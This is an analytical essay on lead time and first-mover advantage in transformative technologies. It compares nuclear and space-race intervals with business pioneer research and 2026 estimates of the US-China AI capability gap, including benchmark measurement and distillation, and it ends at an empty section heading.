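# Lead Time and First-Mover Advantage in Transformative Technology

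## What lead time and first-mover advantage are

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. The four years and one month between the two tests are the American lead time in atomic weapons. The American first-mover advantage is whatever the United States gained from getting the bomb first, beyond what it gained from having the bomb at all.

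Both terms apply to any technology, but most of the debate concerns transformative technologies, meaning those able to change the balance of power or the economy on the scale of nuclear weapons or industrialisation. Many people now put advanced AI in that class. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how a belief has taken hold in the United States that the country is already in an AI race with China. The paper quotes President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and cites writers who think that the first country to reach superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, could take over the world. Other analysts reply that espionage would make any such advantage short-lived. The two camps disagree about how far ahead a country is, what it is ahead in, and what it can gain from being ahead.

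### The basic terms

The leader is the competitor furthest ahead in a technology, and a follower is a competitor still trying to catch up. The frontier is the highest capability anyone has reached by a given date. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a mathematical model of two firms developing a risky technology, likewise defines the frontier as the higher of the two firms' capabilities, where each firm's capability is the total of its past progress.

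Lead time, or a lead, is the time between the leader reaching a given capability and a follower reaching the same one. Nobody knows a lead time for certain until the follower arrives. In 1946 the United States already had a lead in atomic weapons, but its length could only be forecast. For a contest still in progress, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause in AI development, uses "calendar lag", the time since the leader was at the follower's current capability. If a follower's best system today matches what the leader had in the spring, the lag is the time since the spring, whatever happens next.

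Gan distinguishes lead time from catch-up time, the number of months for which the leader could stop and still be ahead. In Gan's model, catch-up time can be longer than lead time because a follower advances partly through its own research and partly by absorbing what the leader has already worked out, and the closer it gets, the less there is left to absorb. In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to reach a leader that has stopped. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are not evidence about real laboratories.

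The difference matters for the safety margin, which is the time or resources a leader can devote to reducing risk before a follower overtakes it. A leader that assumes a six-month lead allows exactly six months of delay may underestimate its margin. It may also overestimate the margin, because in Gan's model a leader that slows down enough for the gap to narrow has less catch-up time left afterwards, even if the follower never passes it.

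A technology can also be unsafe even when the leader has a large safety margin. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* tracks how far the frontier has risen above a safety threshold, which might represent the state of research into making AI systems act as people intend. A leader could be two years ahead of every rival and still be far above that threshold, with plenty of time but a great deal of safety work left to do.

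A race is a contest in which each side speeds up because it expects a loss if another arrives first. Two competitors can both move quickly without racing, so the definition depends on motive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also define racing by motive. An actor races when its main aim in developing frontier AI is to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain) before anyone else. They add that a race needs a finish line, and that there is no such thing as a GDP race. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, allow for a race without a finish line, in which companies hurry simply to stay ahead of each other. With a finish line, arriving a week late may be as bad as arriving a year late, whereas without one, the loser of one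 round can enter the next.

Leads can also exist when at least one side does not think it is racing. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik I, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Five days later, President Eisenhower told reporters that nobody had ever suggested a race to him, apart from some talk of a psychological advantage in world politics. According to NASA's history of the episode, his greatest error was neglecting that psychological side.

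### Four kinds of lead

Someone who says that a country "has a lead" may mean any of four things:

- a lead in knowledge: the leader understands how to make the technology work, and followers do not yet;
- a lead in a working device: the leader has built one and tested it;
- a lead in deployed quantity: the leader has more of them in use, where they can have an effect;
- a lead in the resources that produce the next advance: skilled people, factories, money and, for AI, compute (the computing power used to develop and run AI systems).

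In 1945, the United States led in the atomic bomb itself far more than in the underlying science. When Truman (1949) announced the Soviet test in *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test*, he repeated his point from 1945 that "the essential theoretical knowledge upon which the discovery is based is already widely known". He had first made the point when the American monopoly was new, before he had an obvious reason to say that he saw its end coming.

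The Soviet missile programme shows how all four kinds differ. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and that autumn it launched two Sputniks. American intelligence agencies judged that the missile had "an extremely high priority" and that its development might be a crash programme. According to the CIA (1975), that judgment could be considered the start of the "missile gap" controversy, the dispute over how far the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles. Senator Richard Russell, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, said that the Russians now had "the ultimate weapon".

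The Soviet Union built very few copies of the missile it had tested. Four years after the test, the same agencies estimated in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers able to fire at the United States. The head of Air Force intelligence dissented and put the number at about 50. Both figures are far below the 250 to 300 launchers that the Soviet Union had for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe. The first missile was powerful and reliable but probably too cumbersome to deploy widely. The agencies believed that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build a few and concentrate on a smaller successor.

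The Soviet Union was not far ahead in knowledge either. The US Army's missile team in Alabama received the order to prepare a satellite launch on 8 November 1957, and the first American satellite, Explorer I, went up in January 1958. The team could hardly have done this in under three months without already understanding the problem. As for resources, the editor of *Aviation Week* demanded to know why a nation with "vastly superior scientific, economic, and military potential" was being equalled. The editorial doesn't measure either country's resources, but its complaint only made sense to readers who took American superiority for granted.

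In AI, the four kinds correspond roughly to training methods, a trained model, the number of copies working for users, and the compute and staff available to build the next model. The last two compete for compute. Gan points out that serving customers, research on stronger models and safety research all use the same chips, so a company that deploys its best model widely has less compute left to build the next one.

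One of Gan's scenarios shows how little a lead in the technology itself may be worth to a competitor that is short of resources. Two countries agree to pause AI development for 36 months, and the follower cheats from the first day. It passes the leader's frozen level after about a year and has the better system for the remaining two. The leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to reach AI that outperforms top human experts in every field, in month 39.6, because at equal capability the follower's own research runs at about 13 per cent of the leader's pace. That percentage follows from the scenario's inputs, and a better-equipped follower would keep more of its lead.

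### Being first and gaining from it

"First-mover advantage" is a standard term in business research. Lieberman (2026), in *First mover advantage*, defines it as the benefit a firm gains by entering a new market early, and warns that disadvantages often cancel it. He names four features of a market that can protect a pioneer: technology it can keep to itself, scarce resources it can take before others do, customers who would find it costly to switch, and products that people prefer because others already use them. Without at least one of these, the pioneer's position will not last.

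*First Movers Advantages* (Montgomery and Lieberman, 1988) lists the advantages of arriving later. A follower can use the pioneer's investments without paying for them, wait until it is clear which technology works and what buyers want, enter with a newer technology, and profit from the pioneer's slowness to adapt. vLex's *First-Mover Advantage* therefore distinguishes two stages. In the first, which is the only one that involves lead time, a company must get the chance to be first, through skill or luck. It must then capture the benefits.

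A long lead can bring very little. Book Stacks Unlimited began selling books online in 1992, three years before Amazon opened, but Barnes & Noble bought it in 1996. vLex nevertheless gives Amazon as an example of a first mover in online bookselling. Lieberman describes how this kind of mistake happens. Records and memories often go back only to the first firm that succeeded, so the pioneers that failed drop out of the evidence and being first looks better than it was.

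He also notes that a pioneer may prosper because of the skills that got it there first, and not because it was first. The same difficulty arises with states. In 1945 the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb and also the richest, so it is hard to say which of its later gains came from the head start.

A short lead can have lasting effects. Explorer I followed Sputnik I by less than four months, but Sputnik gave the Soviet Union an enormous boost in world respect, and according to the National Archives the United States surpassed that propaganda success only with its achievements of the 1960s. The Soviet lead also helped the United States. Sputnik crossed international borders without drawing a diplomatic protest, and the Eisenhower administration had been hoping to establish that freedom of space before it launched reconnaissance satellites. Donald Quarles, a senior Pentagon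 official, told the president that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally".

Even a very short lead can bring a very large advantage if the first user can stop the second. Patents are a small-scale example. Where the law favours the first to file, an inventor who files a week before a rival can win the right to exclude that rival for years. The equivalent between states would be a technology that lets its first owner disable a rival state's programme.

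In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe depends heavily on whether the first country to finish developing AI can end the contest. In one version, that country ends the danger for both, for example by intervening against the other's programme. In another, the second country continues until it finishes too. With a 24-month joint pause and a follower that starts six months behind, the probability of catastrophe is 7 per cent in the first version and 79 per cent in the second. Gan states explicitly that the model assumes the power to end the contest rather than deriving it.

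Neither lead time nor first-mover advantage determines the other, but for some technologies the advantage may require a longer lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that this is true of the largest advantage discussed in the AI debate, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, or enough superiority to dominate all rivals. They imagine AI progress as a ladder of capability levels. A lead of one level may never be enough to dominate a rival, and the leader might have to be at level 30 while its competitors were at level 15.

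### An assumption in the AI debate

Nobody has shown that being first in AI carries a large advantage. Askell and colleagues explain how one could arise: an early leader might keep its methods secret or secure scarce hardware, data and researchers before others can. But they also list benefits of coming second, such as free use of the leader's research and a clearer view of the market and the rules, and they cite work arguing that these often outweigh the advantages of being first. They write that the assumption of a first-mover advantage in AI "may not be true", but they adopt it to analyse the more pessimistic cases, in which at least a moderate advantage tempts companies to hurry.

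Policy discussions have been less careful. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the term "durable lead assumption" for the belief that early advantages in AI can become a lasting geopolitical edge, and disputes it because such advantages seem to erode quickly. The belief combines two claims, that the leader will stay ahead and that staying ahead will bring benefits, and each needs its own evidence. A country could keep a lead for a decade and find little use for it, or use a lead to change the rules and then lose it within months.

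This raises the questions of how long leads in transformative technologies last, what their holders gain, and whether leads make development safer. A leader who is well ahead has time to be careful. But the more valuable everyone thinks it is to be first, the more tempted both leader and followers are to save time on safety.

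## How the size of a lead is measured

People measure a lead in two ways. The first is the gap in performance on a single date. If the leader's best system scores 80 on a test and the follower's scores 72, the lead is 8 points. A headline about a gap of 3 per cent uses this measure. The second is the time since the leader reached the follower's current level, as in an estimate that China is eight months behind.

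Dividing a gap in points by the frontier's rate of progress converts it to time. If the frontier rises by 15 points a year, a follower 8 points behind is 8/15 of a year, or about 6.4 months, behind. If the rate doubles to 30 points a year, the same 8 points amount to about 3.2 months, and the leader would have to be 16 points ahead to keep the same lead time.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, run by the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single scale. The frontier on that index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points and four months.

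Simple division would give almost seven months for those 8 points. Part of the difference is probably because the frontier moves in jumps. Suppose two competitors are level until one releases a model that scores 8 points higher. On that day the gap is 8 points but the lag is zero, since the leader was at the follower's level the day before. The lag then grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. A leader that has just made a big jump can therefore be far ahead in points but only a little ahead in months.

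Both calculations measure a backward-looking gap. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) distinguishes this from a forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. This is close to what Gan calls catch-up time, and it has to be forecast because it depends on the follower's future compute and staff.

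### Intervals between the first and second state

Historians can measure a lead more easily because the follower has already acquired the technology. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists the years in which states first acquired several strategic technologies. Calendar years are a coarse measure, and would put Sputnik and Explorer I a year apart even though they launched within four months of each other. The table below therefore uses the dates of the tests and launches.

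| Technology and milestone | First state | Second state | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb, first test | United States, 16 July 1945 | Soviet Union, 29 August 1949 | 49 months |
| Thermonuclear bomb, first test of any high-yield design | United States, 1 November 1952 | Soviet Union, 12 August 1953 | 9 months |
| Thermonuclear bomb, first test of a two-stage design | United States, 1 November 1952 | Soviet Union, 22 November 1955 | 37 months |
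| Satellite, first in orbit | Soviet Union, 4 October 1957 | United States, 31 January 1958 | 4 months |
| Intercontinental missile, first full-range flight | Soviet Union, 21 August 1957 | United States, 28 November 1958 | 15 months |
| Missile whose warheads can each be aimed at a separate target (MIRV), first flight test | United States, 16 August 1968 | Soviet Union, 1973 | about 5 years |

The thermonuclear bomb, which draws energy from the fusion of hydrogen, has two rows because the United States and the Soviet Union first tested different designs. The American device of 1952 used a fission explosion to compress a separate fusion stage, and it released about 10 megatons. The Soviet bomb of August 1953 wrapped layers of fusion fuel around a fission core. It released about 0.4 megatons, mostly from fission, and the design could not be made much more powerful. The Soviet Union first tested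 a two-stage bomb in November 1955. The lead was nine months or three years, depending on which Soviet test is treated as equivalent to the American one.

By a third criterion, the first usable weapon, the Soviet Union could claim to have come first. The American device of 1952 was the size of a small building, whereas a bomber could have carried the Soviet bomb of 1953. The United States did not test a comparably portable thermonuclear design until March 1954. The three-year figure is the better measure of how long the United States alone could make weapons of almost unlimited power, while the nine-month figure better shows when American leaders had to reckon with a Soviet hydrogen bomb of some kind.

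Which country led in intercontinental missiles also depends on the milestone used. The Soviet Union was 15 months ahead at the first full-range flight but slightly behind in deployment. The US Air Force declared its Atlas missile operational in September 1959, and the Soviet armed forces formally accepted theirs in January 1960.

### The American lead over China in 2026

AI has no equivalent of the first nuclear test, so researchers compare scores on many benchmarks. Epoch AI's estimates of China's lag behind the United States go back to 2023. For each day, Epoch takes the score of the best Chinese model so far and counts back to the last day on which the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. On 1 December 2025, for example, the best Chinese score was 145.3, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The best American score had passed that level on 16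 April, when OpenAI released o3 with a score of 146.8, so the lag was about seven and a half months.

Between 2023 and the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14 months. The average is pulled up by the 14-month lag, which dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023. The individual scores are also uncertain. Epoch's confidence interval for Qwen3-Max runs from 139.8 to 153.2, a range equal to almost a year of progress at the frontier.

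Government testers reached similar figures in 2026. In April the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had seen. It put the model about eight months behind the frontier, level with OpenAI's GPT-5 (CAISI, 2026). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) then rated a Chinese model released in June level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. According to The Decoder, the British government's AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months for open models, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025.

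Estimates diverged most over Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced on 16 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the leading American models at front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. Until then, American leaders had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind.

The day after the announcement, with results still coming in, scaling01 calculated the lag on two indexes. Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind American models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, published by a company that compares AI models, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary version of Epoch's index. Each lag is a range because Kimi K3 scored between two American models, and the figure depends on which of them counts as its equal. Fitting a trend line through each country's best models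 and measuring the time between the lines gave a lag of 2.9 months on the first index and 6.1 on the second.

The analyst trusts Epoch's index more as a measure of general ability because more than half of the Artificial Analysis index rests on short coding tasks and tests of AI agents, and because that index does not account for how difficult each benchmark is. On Epoch's scale, the forward-looking gap was much longer than the backward-looking one. The Chinese trend line reaches the estimated level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after that model's launch, with a confidence band of about nine to 14 months.

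ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had fallen from third to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index two months later, because American companies had released newer models. A lag measured in the week of a Chinese model's release will usually be near its lowest point.

The newest figures, from 3 December 2026, show the same movement day by day. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models, measures each open-weight model's lag from the date when a closed public model first scored at least as well. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026) describes his results. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it came out. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, and its lag had grown to 93 days.

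The longest recent figure is nine months, which Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* projected in late November. The article cites Mozilla's estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind in September, and suggests that the gap could reach nine if tighter rules on rented chips and new defences against distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one) slow the Chinese companies. It also cites Epoch's estimate of six to seven months between Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which is a better guide to the measured gap.

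Most 2026 estimates based on broad sets of benchmarks are between four and eight months. The shorter estimates rely on Artificial Analysis's indexes or on tests that the Chinese developers selected.

### How a percentage can shrink while the months do not

Press reports in 2026 often gave the gap as a percentage, and these figures suggest that the American lead shrank rapidly. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 15 per cent early in the year, 9 per cent in May and about 3 per cent in October, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The October figure compares two scores on the LiveBench benchmark, which Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* gives as 81.1 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for Anthropic's model.

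Such a series can arise without any catching up, as CAISI's statistical method shows. The method, borrowed from the theory of school examinations, gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. As ability rises further, the success rate climbs quickly at first, then more slowly as it approaches 100 per cent.

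Suppose the leader's ability rises by one unit every six months and a follower stays exactly six months behind. Their scores on a test whose tasks are all equally hard might change as follows.

| Time | Leader's score | Follower's score | Gap as share of leader's score | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 73.1% | 50.0% | 32% | 6 months |
| After 6 months | 88.1% | 73.1% | 17% | 6 months |
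| After 12 months | 95.3% | 88.1% | 8% | 6 months |
| After 18 months | 98.2% | 95.3% | 3% | 6 months |

The percentage falls by nine-tenths while the lead time doesn't change. Testers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score this close to the maximum. Saturation may not explain the Bloomberg figures, since LiveBench scores in the low 80s leave some room for improvement, and the Chinese models may really have gained ground. To find out, one would need the date when an American model first scored 81.1.

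A gap in points can also widen while the lag in time stays constant, if the frontier speeds up on a scale without a ceiling. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI's chart seemed to show a widening gap, while the Artificial Analysis index showed a fairly steady one. The article suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda, but a constant lag of about eight months behind an accelerating frontier could also explain the widening gap.

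Percentages from different tests can't be compared either. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* quotes a gap of 2.7 per cent for March 2026 from Stanford University's AI Index, which concluded that the gap had "effectively closed". Two months later, Bloomberg Intelligence's figure was three times as large. In late November, Claude Fable 5.2 led Kimi K3.1 Pro by 65 points to 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a gap of 28 per cent. On Artificial Analysis's older index, which Raschka uses, the same two models scored 368 and 337 in early December, a gap of 8 per cent.

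With so many figures to choose from, people can pick one that suits what they already believe. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, observes that evaluations over the past year have consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones, yet commentators keep describing China as catching up. She argues that they mix the capability of models with other things, such as China's electricity supply and its pool of engineers. Those things are evidence about a different kind of lead from the one the evaluations measure.

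### Which tests, and which models

The size of a lag also depends on the field. Kimi K3 was at or near the frontier in front-end coding and in writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, but it was behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest American models in hacking.

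A model can lag by only a few months and still perform much worse, as GLM-5.2 did in hacking. CAISI found that its hacking ability matched that of an American model only four months older. Yet on a benchmark for turning software flaws into working attacks, it earned 21 per cent of the available marks, while Mythos Preview earned 57 per cent. Four months made such a difference because American models had improved so fast in this field. In mathematics the ranking was almost meaningless, because all the models scored 95 per cent or more on CAISI's three tests, and GLM-5.2 beat Mythos Preview on one of them.

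Developers can choose tests on which their models do well. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported for V4 Pro, the model was about as good as American models that were two months old. CAISI estimated a gap of eight months, using benchmarks it had fixed in advance, including two that developers could not easily have trained on. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 per cent on CAISI's private programming test, compared with 78 per cent for GPT-5.5. Moonshot listed 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, and scaling01 noticed that none covered hacking, biology or very long documents.

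Changes in the tests also complicate comparisons over several years. Raschka uses one old version of an index because Artificial Analysis often changes its formula, and a new formula can change the measured gap even when the models stay the same. When the company revised its main index in the autumn of 2026, Chinese models lost ground on the added tests, one of which tracks how often a model makes things up. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, call it a mistake to measure every past model on a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the period in which it was made. Old tests saturate, and replacing them makes it hard to compare new scores with earlier ones. Epoch reduces this problem by linking many benchmarks on one scale, but the uncertainty around each score is wide.

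These methods can only date models that outsiders can test. Most use the day of public release, but American companies often keep their strongest models in-house for months. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The company launched the model for selected partners on 7 April, and on 9 June it released Fable 5, which scores about the same on Epoch's index. Depending on the date chosen, Anthropic reached that level in February, April or June, a difference of up to three and a half months. The February version may have been weaker than the one Anthropic later launched, so the true difference could be smaller.

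ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, reports evidence that Chinese companies tend to rush their models out, which would make release dates understate the American lead. Its analysis adds about two months to account for this, bringing the total to roughly nine. That is one person's estimate, and nobody outside the companies can check it.

The right date to use depends on the purpose. A model has little effect on customers, or on rivals who learn from its published outputs, until it is released. But a company can share an unreleased model with its government and use it to write code for the next one, so the date of first internal use matters more for national security and research.

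## Why some leads last and others erode

Business offers far more pioneers to study than nuclear weapons or AI. In 1988 Lieberman and Montgomery described three of the protections that Lieberman lists today: technological leadership, control of scarce resources and buyers' switching costs. Technological leadership can come from practice as well as from patents or secrecy, since a firm that has made a million units has learned to make the next one cheaply. A pioneer can also buy the best sites or mineral deposits before competition drives up the price. A hospital that has trained its staff on one computer system is unlikely to replace it with one that is only slightly better.

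Followers benefit from the pioneer's inertia, as well as from free research and a clearer view of the market. According to Lieberman and Montgomery, the pioneer may have invested in plant that suits only the old technology, may not want to compete with its own products, or may have grown too rigid to reorganise. Makers of steam locomotives already had the railways as customers, but they failed to respond when diesel engines arrived.

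Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, studied how often pioneers win. Earlier studies had mostly used databases of existing businesses, in which managers reported whether their own firm had been a pioneer. Those studies put the average pioneer's market share at around 30 per cent. Golder and Tellis instead used publications from the time to trace the history of about 500 brands in 50 product categories. They found that 47 per cent of the pioneers had failed, that the average pioneer's market share was 10 per cent, and that pioneers still led in only 11 per cent of the categories.

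A database of existing firms leaves out failed pioneers, and this alone can greatly overstate pioneers' average market share. Suppose that ten firms each open up a new market. Five go out of business, and each of the other five ends up with 20 per cent of its market. A survey of the survivors would give pioneers an average share of 20 per cent, but the average for all ten is 10 per cent. Self-reporting adds to the error, because successful firms tend to think of themselves as pioneers. Chux disposable nappies were on sale from the 1930s, before Procter & Gamble's Pampers, but many people credit Pampers with being the first.

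Golder and Tellis also looked at early leaders, the firms that led their markets when sales first began to grow quickly. Only 8 per cent of these failed, and their average market share was 28 per cent. On average they had entered 13 years after the pioneer. The comparison is somewhat unfair to pioneers, since a firm has to succeed before it can count as an early leader. But a firm that enters more than a decade after the pioneer can still come to lead the market.

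### Late starters among states

In his 1952 essay *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued that countries could also benefit from industrialising late, because they could install the newest machinery without paying for its invention or for older generations of machines. One of his examples was iron and steel. Germany industrialised after Britain but soon had better blast furnaces, and by the early twentieth century southern Russia, which had started even later, was overtaking Germany in furnace equipment. Gaining this advantage required a great deal of capital at once, which large banks raised in Germany and the state raised in Russia.

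In 1937, the Dutch historian Jan Romein described how an early lead can hold the leader back, which he called the handicap of a head start. On a visit to London, he wondered why gas lamps still lit the streets when other European capitals, such as Amsterdam, had electric light. He concluded that London had installed street lighting before most other cities, so it had no pressing reason to pay for a better system.

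Romein and Gerschenkron both explained cases in which a follower overtook the leader, but neither gave a way to predict when that will happen, and many late starters never caught up. Romein's handicap probably affects AI companies less than it affected London, because they replace their chips every few years and their models every few months. Gerschenkron's advantage fits Chinese AI companies better. A large exception is that American law restricts them from buying the best chips, while German steelmakers could install the best furnaces in existence.

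### Why following costs less than leading in AI

A leader has to test the ideas that fail as well as those that work. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments and much less on the final training of the models they release. A follower that knows which experiments succeeded can skip many of the others.

Sometimes a lead erodes because competitors learn that an approach works, even if they don't learn how. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI disclosed little about its methods, but DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson (2026) explain in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that researchers had long speculated about this approach, and that the release of o1 settled whether it would work at scale.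 Competitors could then commit resources to it knowing that it worked. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, although its figure for o1 is largely a guess.

Followers can even choose which field to enter because of a leader's success. *The Imitation Trap*, an article in AI Under Heaven, a newsletter on Chinese AI, cites a source familiar with DeepSeek who thinks the company would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT in 2022. DeepSeek had also been considering nuclear fusion and air taxis. This is one anonymous person's opinion, but it fits the timing.

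Rivals can learn from published research how a breakthrough was made, as well as that it is possible. Google's researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. A small academic team needed only a partial description to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. People who change jobs also take unpublished knowledge with them.

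Both of these channels also run from follower to leader. Arbel and Tokson mention reports that Meta set up "war rooms" to work out DeepSeek's techniques after R1 came out. Staff often move to the leaders too, partly because the leaders pay more. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers' salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. If leader and follower learn equally from each other, the exchange speeds up both without closing the gap.

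Theft could close a lead more suddenly. Soviet spies could pass on the design of an atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to build one. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the finished product and needs only chips to run it. Arbel and Tokson consider AI companies' data centres softer targets than classified government facilities. They know of at least one breach of a major AI company, and others may have gone unnoticed.

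A follower can also save money by waiting. AI companies pay high prices for new datasets and simulated tasks for training their models, and suppliers often sell the same products more widely and far more cheaply some months later. ChinaTalk calls all these benefits "drafting", a cycling term for saving effort by riding close behind another rider.

Copying a leader takes time. Epoch AI points out that a follower who fully understood a new model on the day of its release would still need to train its own version. If that takes three months, the leader gains another three months of progress.

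### Distillation

Companies commonly distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about Chinese companies that train on the outputs of American models without permission. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that Anthropic had found that three Chinese companies had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million interactions with its model Claude. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic considered such use a breach of contract. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months.

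The technique helps followers because of how companies now train frontier models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a hard problem many times and receives a reward when it succeeds. This takes a lot of compute, and American companies now use more than half of theirs for it and related methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A follower can train on the successful answers without running all the failed attempts. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own best model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent.

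Distillation doesn't transfer all of the original model's abilities. In Epoch AI's comparison, R1 scored 79.8 per cent on a mathematics competition. Among several smaller models trained on its outputs, the largest, which was almost as big as R1 by one measure, scored 72.6 per cent, and the smallest scored 28.9 per cent. Distilled models may also do well on popular benchmarks but remain weaker elsewhere, especially at recalling facts. Followers still need to do their own reinforcement learning to build a model that can reason across many kinds of task.

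### How many months distillation is worth

The best-known estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. As ChinaTalk describes the estimate, the leading American companies have access to about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Judging by how capability has grown with compute in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP then estimates that unauthorised distillation shortens the lead by about 6.5 months, leaving it close to the one that testers measure.

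80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, an article by an organisation that gives career advice, puts the same estimate another way: distillation is worth as much to Chinese companies as four times the chips. The two versions agree if every doubling of compute is worth the same number of months. A ratio of 16 is four doublings, so each is worth 13/4, or 3.25, months. A fourfold gain is two doublings, or 6.5 months. In general,

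lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(compute ratio).

Other writers use lower ratios. Scott Alexander's blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on Astral Codex Ten, starts from 10 to 1. *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American AI company Anthropic, cites a study that expects about 11 to 1 if the United States tightens its restrictions. That forecast is lower than IFP's figure for the present even though it assumes tighter restrictions, which shows how rough these counts are. Applying the formula to all three ratios gives the following leads.

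| American compute for each unit of Chinese compute | Lead from compute alone | Lead left if distillation equals four times the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 13.0 months | 6.5 months |
| 11 | 11.2 months | 4.7 months |
| 10 | 10.8 months | 4.3 months |

All the leads in the last column fall within the four-to-eight-month range measured by most broad tests in 2026, so the measured gap cannot be used to determine which ratio is right.

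The estimate also depends on Chinese companies using their compute about as efficiently as American ones. Some people think a shortage of compute has made Chinese companies more efficient, and DeepSeek has invented methods that save compute. Epoch AI doubts that this gives Chinese companies an overall advantage, since finding better methods takes experiments, and experiments take compute. Reasoning models and the transformer came from companies with plenty of compute.

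The value of distillation is the least certain part. IFP estimated it partly from experiments with R1, in which the savings varied enormously from test to test. Epoch AI found that distillation replaced several times as much initial training on one set of science questions, and hundreds of times as much or more on a set of mathematics problems. For general ability, Epoch AI guesses that the saving is severalfold, which is consistent with IFP's factor of four but hardly confirms it.

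If compute alone explains a lead of 13 months and distillation reduces it to the measured 6.5, then published ideas, hiring, theft and cheaper data have no net effect. That could be true of ideas and staff, which move in both directions, but it is less plausible for falling data costs, which help only the follower. ChinaTalk therefore suspects that the total benefit of following is somewhat more than 6.5 months.

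A direct test of how much distillation helps a Chinese model would require training the same model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by a security think tank in Washington, explains that outsiders cannot do this because they have neither the original model nor the data, and the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores don't show the effect of distillation clearly either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming than on abstract puzzles, but this may be because programming skill is easier to distil or because Chinese companies care more about programming.

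The nearest thing to an experiment is the decision by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, not to distil other companies' models. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told his staff about the decision in July 2026 and acknowledged that it was causing the company to fall behind. ByteDance is much richer than most Chinese AI companies, so distillation must be hard to replace even with money. Nobody has published how many months the decision set the company back.

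### What export controls have achieved

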